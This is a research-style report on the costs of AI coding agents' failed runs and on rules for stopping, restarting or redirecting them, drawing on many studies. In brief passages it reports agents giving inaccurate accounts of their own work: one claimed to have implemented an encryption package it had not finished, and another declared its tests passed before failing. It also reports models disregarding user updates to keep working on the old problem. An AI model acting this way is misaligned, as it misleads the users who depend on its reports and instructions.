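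But people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to how much work an agent will need. Experts had rated the 500 problems by how long a professional would take, and these ratings agreed only modestly with token use (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agents used more tokens on about 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes than on the average problem rated over an hour. So even an experienced developer can learn from an unexpectedly long run that a task is harder for the agent than it looked.

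Token use also rises much more for some models than for others when they are failing. Bai and colleagues compared 100 problems that none of their eight models solved with 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens on the unsolved problems, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra. They suggest this is probably because models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task and so keep retrying and rereading. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the gaps may now be a different size.

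A high bill would be more informative if the user had a good forecast to compare it with. The agents' own forecasts were too inaccurate for this, and they could also be expensive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much predicting a task's cost as doing the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) later showed that a cheap probe can predict what a new coding task will cost, so better forecasts may be possible without asking the agent.

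### What failed runs cost

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, measured how much more a failed run costs with a newer model. They gave Claude Code with Opus 4.8 sixty tasks, ten from each of six software projects, and ran each task once. Ten runs failed. They made up 17% of the tasks but 32% of the spending, so the average failed run cost about 2.35 times as much as the average successful one:

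(32% ÷ 10) ÷ (68% ÷ 50) = 3.2% ÷ 1.36% ≈ 2.35.

Even so, two thirds of the money went to runs that succeeded. Someone who checked on the agent at a randomly chosen dollar of spending would have found a run that would eventually fail about one time in three, roughly double the failure rate across all runs.

The difference in length between failed and successful runs varied widely between projects. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, failed runs averaged 45 steps (rounds of the agent's work) and successful ones 20. In Sphinx, a documentation tool, the averages were 36 and 31. A limit of 33 steps would have stopped a typical Matplotlib failure well before its end, but in Sphinx it would probably have stopped many successful runs too.

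Li and colleagues conclude that no universal limit can identify failures. Their sample includes only two failed runs in Matplotlib and four in Sphinx. Each task was run only once, so the comparison can't show whether the failures were expensive because the tasks were hard or because the attempts went badly.

### Stopping after a set number of steps

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing a time limit on agents when they compared their trained monitor, FailFast, with a baseline that uses only the step count. They set the baseline to stop about 5% of successful runs. FailFast is a small language model that uses the problem description, the agent's last eight steps and how far the run has progressed.

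The main comparison used 100 problems, with five runs of the open model Qwen3.6-27B on each. Left alone, 333 of the 500 runs succeeded and 167 failed. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Rule and target for false stops | Runs stopped | Would have failed | Would have succeeded | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration only, 5% | 49 | 33 | 16 | 11.4% |
| FailFast, 5% | 67 | 51 | 16 | 20.4% |
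| Duration only, 25% | 164 | 85 | 79 | 33.7% |
| FailFast, 25% | 194 | 114 | 80 | 49.0% |

At the 5% setting, the duration-only rule stopped 19.8% of the runs that would have failed. Of all the runs it stopped, 67.3% would have failed. FailFast made the same number of false stops but stopped 30.5% of the failing runs, and 76.1% of the runs it stopped would have failed.

For a rule that looks only at length, precision is also the chance that a run reaching the limit will fail. The chance of success fell from 67% at the start to 33% at that point. The drop was nearly the same in the earlier invented example of 100 runs, where a waiting user needed a fairly valuable result to justify continuing. A user whose run has reached the limit therefore has a reason to consider stopping it.

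But only one run in ten lasted that long. Of the 167 failed runs, 134 ended before the limit, presumably because the agent submitted a fix that didn't work. Interrupting long runs would not have caught those failures.

A stricter limit catches more failures but also stops many more runs that would have succeeded. When the duration-only rule was tightened from the 5% setting to the 25% setting, it stopped another 115 runs, 63 of which would have succeeded. Stopping only the longest tenth of runs would have been right two times in three, compared with about half the time for the longest third.

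The test may also make long runs look more likely to fail than they are, because every run had to end by step 100. Some runs that reached this limit might have succeeded with more time, but they would probably count as failures here.

Length was less useful for spotting failures by the better models in the study:

| Model | Problems solved when left alone | Failures caught by the duration-only rule, 5% setting |
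|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 17.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models produce a few extremely long failures, which are easy to catch by counting steps. If so, a step limit might catch even fewer failures by today's strongest models, although four models are too few to establish a trend. At the 25% setting on Gemini 3 Flash, 41% of the runs that the duration-only rule stopped would have failed. That is only slightly better than stopping runs at random, since about 33% of all the model's runs failed.

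A time limit would probably work less well than a step limit, because slow test suites and busy servers also add time and have little to do with whether the agent's fix is right.

Most of FailFast's advantage over the duration-only rule seems to come from reading the agent's recent steps. When Wang and colleagues removed those steps from its input, its failure capture at the 5% setting fell from 30.5% to 22.8%, only three percentage points above the duration-only rule.

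Less direct signals helped little on the same model. Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, predict failure from the model's confidence in the words it generates, the length of its output and the overlap between neighbouring steps. They designed the method for agents that run on a laptop, where a failed run drains the battery. In their tests, it cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% while stopping fewer than 5% of successful runs. But when Wang and colleagues retrained it on their own data and let it check every step, it saved 12.5% of tokens at the 5% setting, barely more than using the step count alone.

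### Why step counts can seem useless

Liang and colleagues report a result in *StopLoss* that appears to contradict this. They tested how well the number of steps predicts failure and found that it did no better than chance. Their score measures how often a moment from a failing run ranks as riskier than a moment from a successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Across two sets of problems and two models, the step count scored between 0.471 and 0.528.

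The two results are compatible because Liang and colleagues compare moments at which the runs had cost similar amounts. They divide the moments into four bands by spending, calculate a score within each band and average the results. They do this because moments from failing runs tend to come later and after more spending. The comparison shows whether a monitor provides information beyond how much the run has cost, but it also removes most of the information a step count could provide.

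Step count can look useless for predicting failure when we compare runs that have taken the same number of steps, even if a step limit would separate the failures from the successes perfectly. Suppose 70 runs succeed at step 20 and 30 runs fail at step 40. A limit of 21 steps would stop every failing run and no successful one. But at step 10, all 100 runs have the same step count, so we can't use it to tell which will fail. After step 20, there are no successful runs left to compare with the failures.

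Liang and colleagues found that failed runs were longer than successful ones with both models and on both sets of problems. They don't report what would have happened if they had stopped runs at a fixed number of steps or dollars, so their study can't confirm or refute the savings Wang and colleagues measured.

Their results are more useful for showing how much a reader can learn from the agent's work when spending is roughly equal. Their main monitor saw the step count and the last three actions with their results, and scored between 0.561 and 0.622. General-purpose models that read the same excerpts did better, scoring between 0.598 and 0.747. The highest score came from Claude Opus 5 judging runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

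### Letting the agent judge its own progress

Lin and colleagues used replayed runs to test a rule that stops the agent the first time its own model answers that the task is impossible. The rule uses neither a step limit nor a separate monitor.

Across the five models, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If half of all runs normally succeed, a drop of 4.2 points means losing about one success in twelve.

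| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% |

These percentages are much higher than FailFast's, but they are shares of the tokens in failed runs, while Wang and colleagues report shares of all tokens. If failed runs account for 32% of spending, as they did in the Claude Code test, savings of 28% to 64% on those runs come to about 9% to 20% of the total. This conversion is rough because the tasks and models were different.

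The savings also exclude the cost of questioning the agent's model, which would have to reread the conversation and answer an extra question at every step, in successful runs as well as failed ones. Lin and colleagues asked their questions after the runs had finished, partly to keep this cost separate from the cost of the task.

The result is surprising because the same models usually recognised failure late. However, that finding is about individual answers, and the rule stops a run after a single answer of "impossible". A model that gives this answer at one step in five will probably give it at least once during a long run, even if most of its answers are optimistic.

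The same feature makes false stops more likely. Lin and colleagues report that the models wrongly declared a task impossible in 2.2% to 6.6% of checks during successful runs. A successful run with ten checks has ten chances to end early, so this rate isn't comparable with the 5% setting in the FailFast experiment, which is a percentage of whole runs.

Some runs in this test counted as failures because they exceeded a budget. In the box-pushing puzzle, for example, the limit was 2,500 tokens. A model's correct answer of "impossible" may therefore have been based on how few tokens it had left, not on a flaw in its approach. The savings were largest in a warehouse-management task and in software repair, and close to zero in a search task, where most runs ended before the model detected a problem.

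### Repetition as a sign of trouble

A user may see an agent hit the same error twice and conclude that it is stuck. In the 60 Claude Code runs, this was a weak signal. Li and colleagues found that 45 runs repeated an earlier error, including 36 of the 50 successful ones:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated an earlier error | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Never repeated an error | 1 | 14 | 7% |
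| All runs | 10 | 50 | 17% |

A repeated error raised the risk of failure only from 17% to 20%. Stopping runs at the first repeated error would have caught nine of the ten failures but also ended 72% of the successful runs. About half of all spending came after a run's first repeated error, and more than half of that went to runs that succeeded.

Repeatedly opening or editing the same file may not be a better sign of failure than cost is. Bai and colleagues link the repetition in expensive attempts to failure, but they sorted attempts by cost rather than by whether they succeeded. Since the more expensive attempts succeeded about as often as most of the others, the repetition may explain why they cost more without showing that they were likely to fail.

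Individual cases from Liang and colleagues show that a short look at a run can mislead. At step 20 of one run, the agent kept trying to recover its terminal, and the screen was echoing its keystrokes. Their monitor gave the run a failure score of 0.955 out of 1 and stopped it, but the complete run passed its tests. In another run, the agent reported that its own tests had passed and it was ready to finish. That run never scored above 0.550, so the monitor let it continue, and it failed.

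Li and colleagues therefore combine repetition with other evidence. Their controller finds the length that 90% of successful runs in the same project stay within and sets a threshold 25% above it. When a run exceeds this threshold, or when errors pile up or repeat, a language model reviews the recent work and judges whether the agent is stuck or making progress on a difficult task.

If the reviewing model is confident that the agent is stuck, the controller first prompts the agent to try a different approach. It ends the run only if the problem returns and the reviewing model again finds the agent stuck. The controller can overrule a favourable review only when a run has lasted two and a half times the length limit and also shows many errors, repeated failures and constant editing.

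On a larger set of 277 tasks, this guard alone cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The success rate rose by 1.5 points with Sonnet 5 and fell by 1.4 points with Opus 4.8. The savings are modest compared with the 32% of spending that went to failed runs in the smaller test. Some of the spending on a failed run comes before anyone could tell that it will fail, and a cautious rule lets many doubtful runs continue.

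### What carries over to people

A person's patience, unlike most of these rules, isn't tuned on finished runs. A run that feels too long to someone may be in the longest tenth of runs or only in the longest half, and the evidence for stopping it is much weaker in the second case.

Even a carefully chosen limit can fail when the work changes. Liang and colleagues set their monitor to stop about 5% of successful runs. It stopped 3 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 306 successful runs (1%) on SWE-bench Verified, but with the same setting it stopped 40 of the model's 144 (28%) on SWE-bench Pro, a different set of problems. Successful runs on SWE-bench Pro were typically longer, which gave the monitor more chances to make a mistake, and its scores may also have shifted. For similar reasons, a developer who has learned how long an agent takes on one project could misjudge it on another.

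Frequent checks raise the risk of stopping a good run. Ruan and colleagues point out that a successful run must survive every check. If a user has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a good run at each check, then ten independent checks will end 18% of good runs. In practice, the same runs may look bad each time, so the share wrongly stopped would be lower.

Checks in the first few moments are probably the least useful. Ruan and colleagues tested predictors that used only outward signs, such as error messages and the amount of text the agent had produced. These predictors were barely better than chance in the first round and became informative around the third or fourth. Predictors based on the model's internal activity did much better from the start, but users can't see that activity. The experiments used small models in a crafting game and a simulated shop, so outward signs could become informative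 at a different point in a long programming task.

Unlike a step limit, a person can read the agent's work. Results from Claude Opus 5 give some idea of how much this could help, although Liang and colleagues also tuned its stopping point on finished runs. Given excerpts of the last three steps, Opus 5 would have stopped 32 of 99 failing runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 of 326 successful ones. The main StopLoss monitor stopped no runs in either group. A developer who knows the code and has seen the whole run might do at least as well as Opus 5.

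But Pu and colleagues found in interviews that many users can't follow what the agent is doing. If these users stop a run because it seems slow, they are acting much like the duration-only rule, but without its carefully chosen limit. They could still compare the run with earlier successful runs in the same project, as the controller by Li and colleagues does, and ask the agent to change its approach before stopping it.

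## What a stop saves and what it throws away

A false stop interrupts a run that would have succeeded, so the user loses the result and the money already spent on it. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 70 succeed, for an average of $1.43 per success. Stopping 15 of the failures halfway saves $7.50. The table shows what happens if the user also makes some false stops halfway through.

| Runs stopped halfway | Total spending | Successes | Cost per success |
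|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | 70 | $1.43 |
| 15 failures | $92.50 | 70 | $1.32 |
| 15 failures and 3 successes | $91.00 | 67 | $1.36 |
| 15 failures and 10 successes | $87.50 | 60 | $1.46 |

The break-even point is about eight false stops. With fewer, each success still costs less than it would if the user had never stopped anything.

Cost per success leaves out what the lost results were worth. With three false stops, the user saves $9 and loses three results, a saving of $3 per lost result. Anyone who values a bug fix at more than $3 is worse off. The measure also leaves out the user's time. If a run takes ten minutes and the user waits for it, with their time worth $60 an hour, each stop saves another $5. The 18 stops then save $99 in total, or $33 per lost result, so stopping makes sense for anyone who values a fix at less than $33.

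The same problem affects real stopping rules. At its 25% setting, the duration-only rule that Wang and colleagues tested lowered cost per success by about 13%, but it also gave up 79 solved problems. If its 500 runs cost an average of $1 each, the rule saved about $169, or $2.13 for each solved problem it gave up.

### Starting again, with and without the earlier work

People who stop an agent often still want the job done, so the harm from a false stop depends on how easily they can get the result another way. Wang and colleagues tested this with automatic stops. Whenever their monitor stopped a run, they gave the same task to a new run of the same model with an empty conversation. In one version, the new run started from the original code. In the other, it could also inspect, apply or remove the stopped run's edits, which were not applied at first and which the instructions described as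 unverified.

On Qwen3.6-27B, with the monitor at its 25% setting, the published percentages imply these results for 500 runs:

| | Restart from nothing | Restart with earlier edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (66.6% without any stops) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Stopped failures that the new run solved | 23 of 114 | 33 of 114 |
| False stops that the new run failed to solve | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
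| Extra tokens, after savings from stopping | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Restarting from nothing rescued 23 failures but lost 22 successes, a net gain of one task. Keeping the edits led to 25 more solved tasks, 15 of which came from repairing false stops. Keeping partial work therefore matters most when many stops are mistakes, which is likely when people stop agents out of impatience. The other two models showed the same pattern, but the advantage of keeping the edits was only about two percentage points.

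Even the better restart raised the cost per success, so someone who stops an agent to save money shouldn't expect a restart to help. At $1 per ordinary run, each success cost $1.50 without stops, $1.77 when the agent restarted from nothing, and $2.00 when it restarted with the edits. Each additional solved task cost about $8.40, which is a good price for a valuable fix.

The timing of the stop also matters. After the alarm went off, Wang and colleagues let the agent make its next edit, then stopped the run once five steps had passed without another edit. When they cut runs off immediately, 18.8% of the false stops stayed unsolved, compared with 8.8% when they waited. Someone about to press Esc while an agent is changing several files may do better to let it finish the change first.

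In Claude Code, pressing Esc leaves the agent's edits in place, so an impatient stop can waste little time and money if the user continues from there. It wastes more if the user throws the edits away. Saving the code may not be enough either. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a copy of the code changes doesn't preserve any packages the agent installed, services it started or databases it filled.

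### Why restarting from nothing rarely pays

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, replayed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents to compare restarting with letting a run continue. They stopped some runs after 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task, with both attempts sharing one token budget. Letting the first run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 settings.

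With a budget of 75,000 tokens and a rule that stopped the less promising half of runs, the results were:

| Agent set-up and model | Solved by continuing | Solved with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

The replacement had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the code again. Attempts at the same task also tended to end the same way, so the second often failed where the first would have. The early part of a run was almost no help in predicting which attempts at a given task would succeed, so the rule couldn't pick out the unlucky ones.

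Restarting can still be the right choice when runs either finish quickly or get stuck. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gives a formula for this. If each new attempt has an independent chance *F* of succeeding before a cutoff, and the budget allows *q* attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *F*)^*q*.

Suppose half of all attempts succeed within five minutes and the rest never do. Restarting every five minutes gives a 94% chance of success within 20 minutes, compared with 50% for a single run. But if every attempt needs 12 minutes, restarting every five minutes never succeeds, while waiting always does. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* proves that no fixed cutoff beats waiting under all possible patterns of completion times, so a user who restarts after a set time is assuming a particular pattern. The 94% figure also overstates the benefit of restarting,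 because it treats attempts at the same task as independent when they aren't.

### When the earlier work gets in the way

Keeping everything also has risks. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol that had spent more than eight hours rebuilding a program called delta. When the session resumed, it spent almost all of the next hour on syntax highlighting, which accounted for only one of its 173 failing tests, and it passed no more tests than before. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code checked many features and made progress within half an hour. On two other projects, the resumed session kept improving, and a fresh session's early lead was only about half a percentage point.

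Partly finished code can also mislead an agent, as the conversation did in that case. *SWE-Residual* (2026) had agents continue another agent's unfinished work. They often treated the existing work as the definition of the job and left its mistakes alone. One agent reported that it had implemented the requested encryption package, but it hadn't touched a file that it had changed when it started from clean code. The restart by Wang and colleagues partly guards against both problems, since it drops the old conversation and makes keeping the old edits optional.

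New guidance can matter more than the choice between resuming and restarting. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) took 223 failed runs by a small open coding model and restored each one to just before its first change to the project's source code. This kept the model's investigation and discarded its faulty repair.

| How the failed task continued | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Resumed with no new guidance | 9 of 223 |
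| Resumed with a request to reconsider | 13 of 223 |
| Resumed with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 of 223 |
| Started over with the same plan | 81 of 223 |

Starting over solved two more tasks, but it needed twice as many model calls and 22% more tokens. The plan made most of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the model it was advising, so a user could expect a similar benefit only if they told the agent something it didn't already know.

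### Telling a model to hurry

Someone who is short of time could also ask the agent to speed up. The most detailed evidence comes from models that solve problems without tools. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) recorded models' reasoning on maths and programming problems, cut it off partway and inserted a demand for an immediate answer, a request to answer faster or a change to the problem.

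Models made to answer immediately generally did better the more reasoning they had already done. But they didn't always answer quickly. When cut off early on hard problems, they sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they did this in code comments.

The request to answer faster did little harm on easy problems. On harder ones, accuracy fell by up to 30%, largely because of a failure that Wu and colleagues call panic, in which a model drops its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer. They counted how often OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B broke off like this:

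| Share of reasoning done when the request arrived | Competition maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 5% |
| 30% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 19% | 7% |
| 70% | 11% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |

GPT-OSS-120B did so 52.8% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the smaller 20B version. Asking late caused less panic but also saved less. At the 90% point, some models wrote more than they would have without the request.

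Stating a limit may not work any better. Nabi and colleagues found that telling a coding agent its token budget had no more effect than adding a sentence with no useful content, when the system enforced the limit in both cases. They tested only one such sentence. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that, for models negotiating with each other, a reminder at every turn to act with urgency worked better than a countdown. But a coding agent that hurries can skip its tests, so the same reminder might do more harm in coding than in negotiation.

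### Changing the task midway

New information can be harder for a model to use than a request to hurry. When Wu and colleagues changed the problem late in the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60%. Some models doubted that the change was real and continued with the old problem. Wu and colleagues also tested adding a sentence, written as if by the model itself, confirming that the update came from the user. It fixed this behaviour on the two easier sets of maths problems but only partly on harder tasks. With that sentence, models usually needed fewer tokens to take in the change than to start again.

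*When Users Change Their Mind* tested updates to web-browsing agents on 165 tasks. In the main experiment, the update arrived 60% of the way through and contained information the agent needed. When the update added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44%. The update made Opus write about 8% more tokens and Sonnet about 22% more. Agents in the comparison runs never received the missing information, so these results don't show how much accuracy the agents lost by getting it late.

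Timing affected the two models differently:

| When the update arrived | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the way through | 47% | 47% |
| 40% | 56% | 44% |
| 60% | 55% | 41% |
| 80% | 57% | 42% |

Opus seems to have made better use of the work it had already done. Sonnet's decline is only eight tasks, so it could be due to chance. In a typical failure, the agent acknowledged a new starting point for a journey but left the old one in the route planner, so it reported the wrong travel times.

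Two tests offer some evidence on newer models. Wu and colleagues couldn't insert messages into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they had GPT-5.4-Mini write out its reasoning as part of its answer. The model also panicked and doubted updates. *EchoChain* (2026) interrupted voice models while they were speaking, and none handled more than half of 200 conversations correctly. Neither test involved a coding agent, which may handle a new message more easily because it usually reads it between tool calls.

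### Alternatives to an outright stop

Someone worried about time or cost can do several things short of abandoning the run. No study has directly compared these options in people's own work, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on the evidence for each.

| Response | What it costs | When it beats an outright stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The remaining tokens and time | Success is still likely, or a test result is due soon |
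| Look at the work | The user's attention | The user can recognise a wrong approach |
| Ask for a status report | Roughly one extra round | The screen doesn't show what is left to do |
| Tell the agent to finish | One message and the risk of a rushed answer | The useful work is already done |
| Stop and resume | The cancelled action, and more for input if the cache has expired | A command has hung, or the user needs the allowance for something urgent |
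| Stop and start again | The earlier exploration, and the edits if the user discards them | The agent no longer responds to corrections |

A single review of an agent's work can be worth far more than it costs. When Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review live runs just before the agent first changed the source code, the share of tasks solved rose from 50.2% to 65.0%. The review cost about 5 cents per task, and the agent used slightly fewer tokens. Repeated reviews raised the share to 67.6%, but they cost about 46 cents per task and the agent used nearly twice as many tokens. The gain over a single review was small enough to be chance.

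Frequent checks can cost more than they save. In one test by Liang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 checked runs every few steps and avoided 16% of the spending. But the checks cost 45% of what the runs would have cost, so each solved task cost about a third more.

Advice can also do harm. When Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 correct agents as they worked, the share of tasks solved rose from 48.2% to 52.4% for a weaker model but fell from 66.6% to 63.4% for a stronger one. A user who only vaguely senses that something is wrong may do better to ask a question than to give an instruction.

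A status report usually costs only a few cents if the cache is still active. Its main weakness is that agents tend to underestimate how much work remains. Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between how capable a model was and how well it judged its budget. Users should probably ask which tests pass and what the agent has changed, rather than how long the rest will take, because they can check the answers to the first two questions.

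Telling an agent to finish makes the most sense once it has a usable result. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a system that answers short questions accepted some answers before the model had finished reasoning. This cut the average time by 34%, from 7.5 to 5 seconds, and the system got only two fewer answers right out of 768. A coding agent whose tests already pass may be in a similar position. An agent that is still looking for the cause of a bug has no result to hand over yet, and hurrying it could lead it to guess.

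The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends correcting an agent by typing a message while it works rather than interrupting it, because an interruption can make the agent repeat reasoning. The message should state that the agent doesn't need to start over. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, suggests the same approach when a command is taking too long.

If the agent itself has frozen, a message won't help, and stopping and resuming loses little. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), agents played games that could last many hours, and a supervising program restarted any agent that showed no activity for more than 30 minutes. The program kept the game and the agent's files, and started the new session with instructions to work out the situation from them.

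Starting again is the better choice when the agent keeps building on a misunderstanding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises restarting from an up-to-date statement of the task once corrections no longer change how the agent interprets it. The user then has to write down everything that still matters, because the new run has no record of the approaches already tried and rejected. If that takes ten minutes and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs $10, which is more than the tokens cost for most runs.
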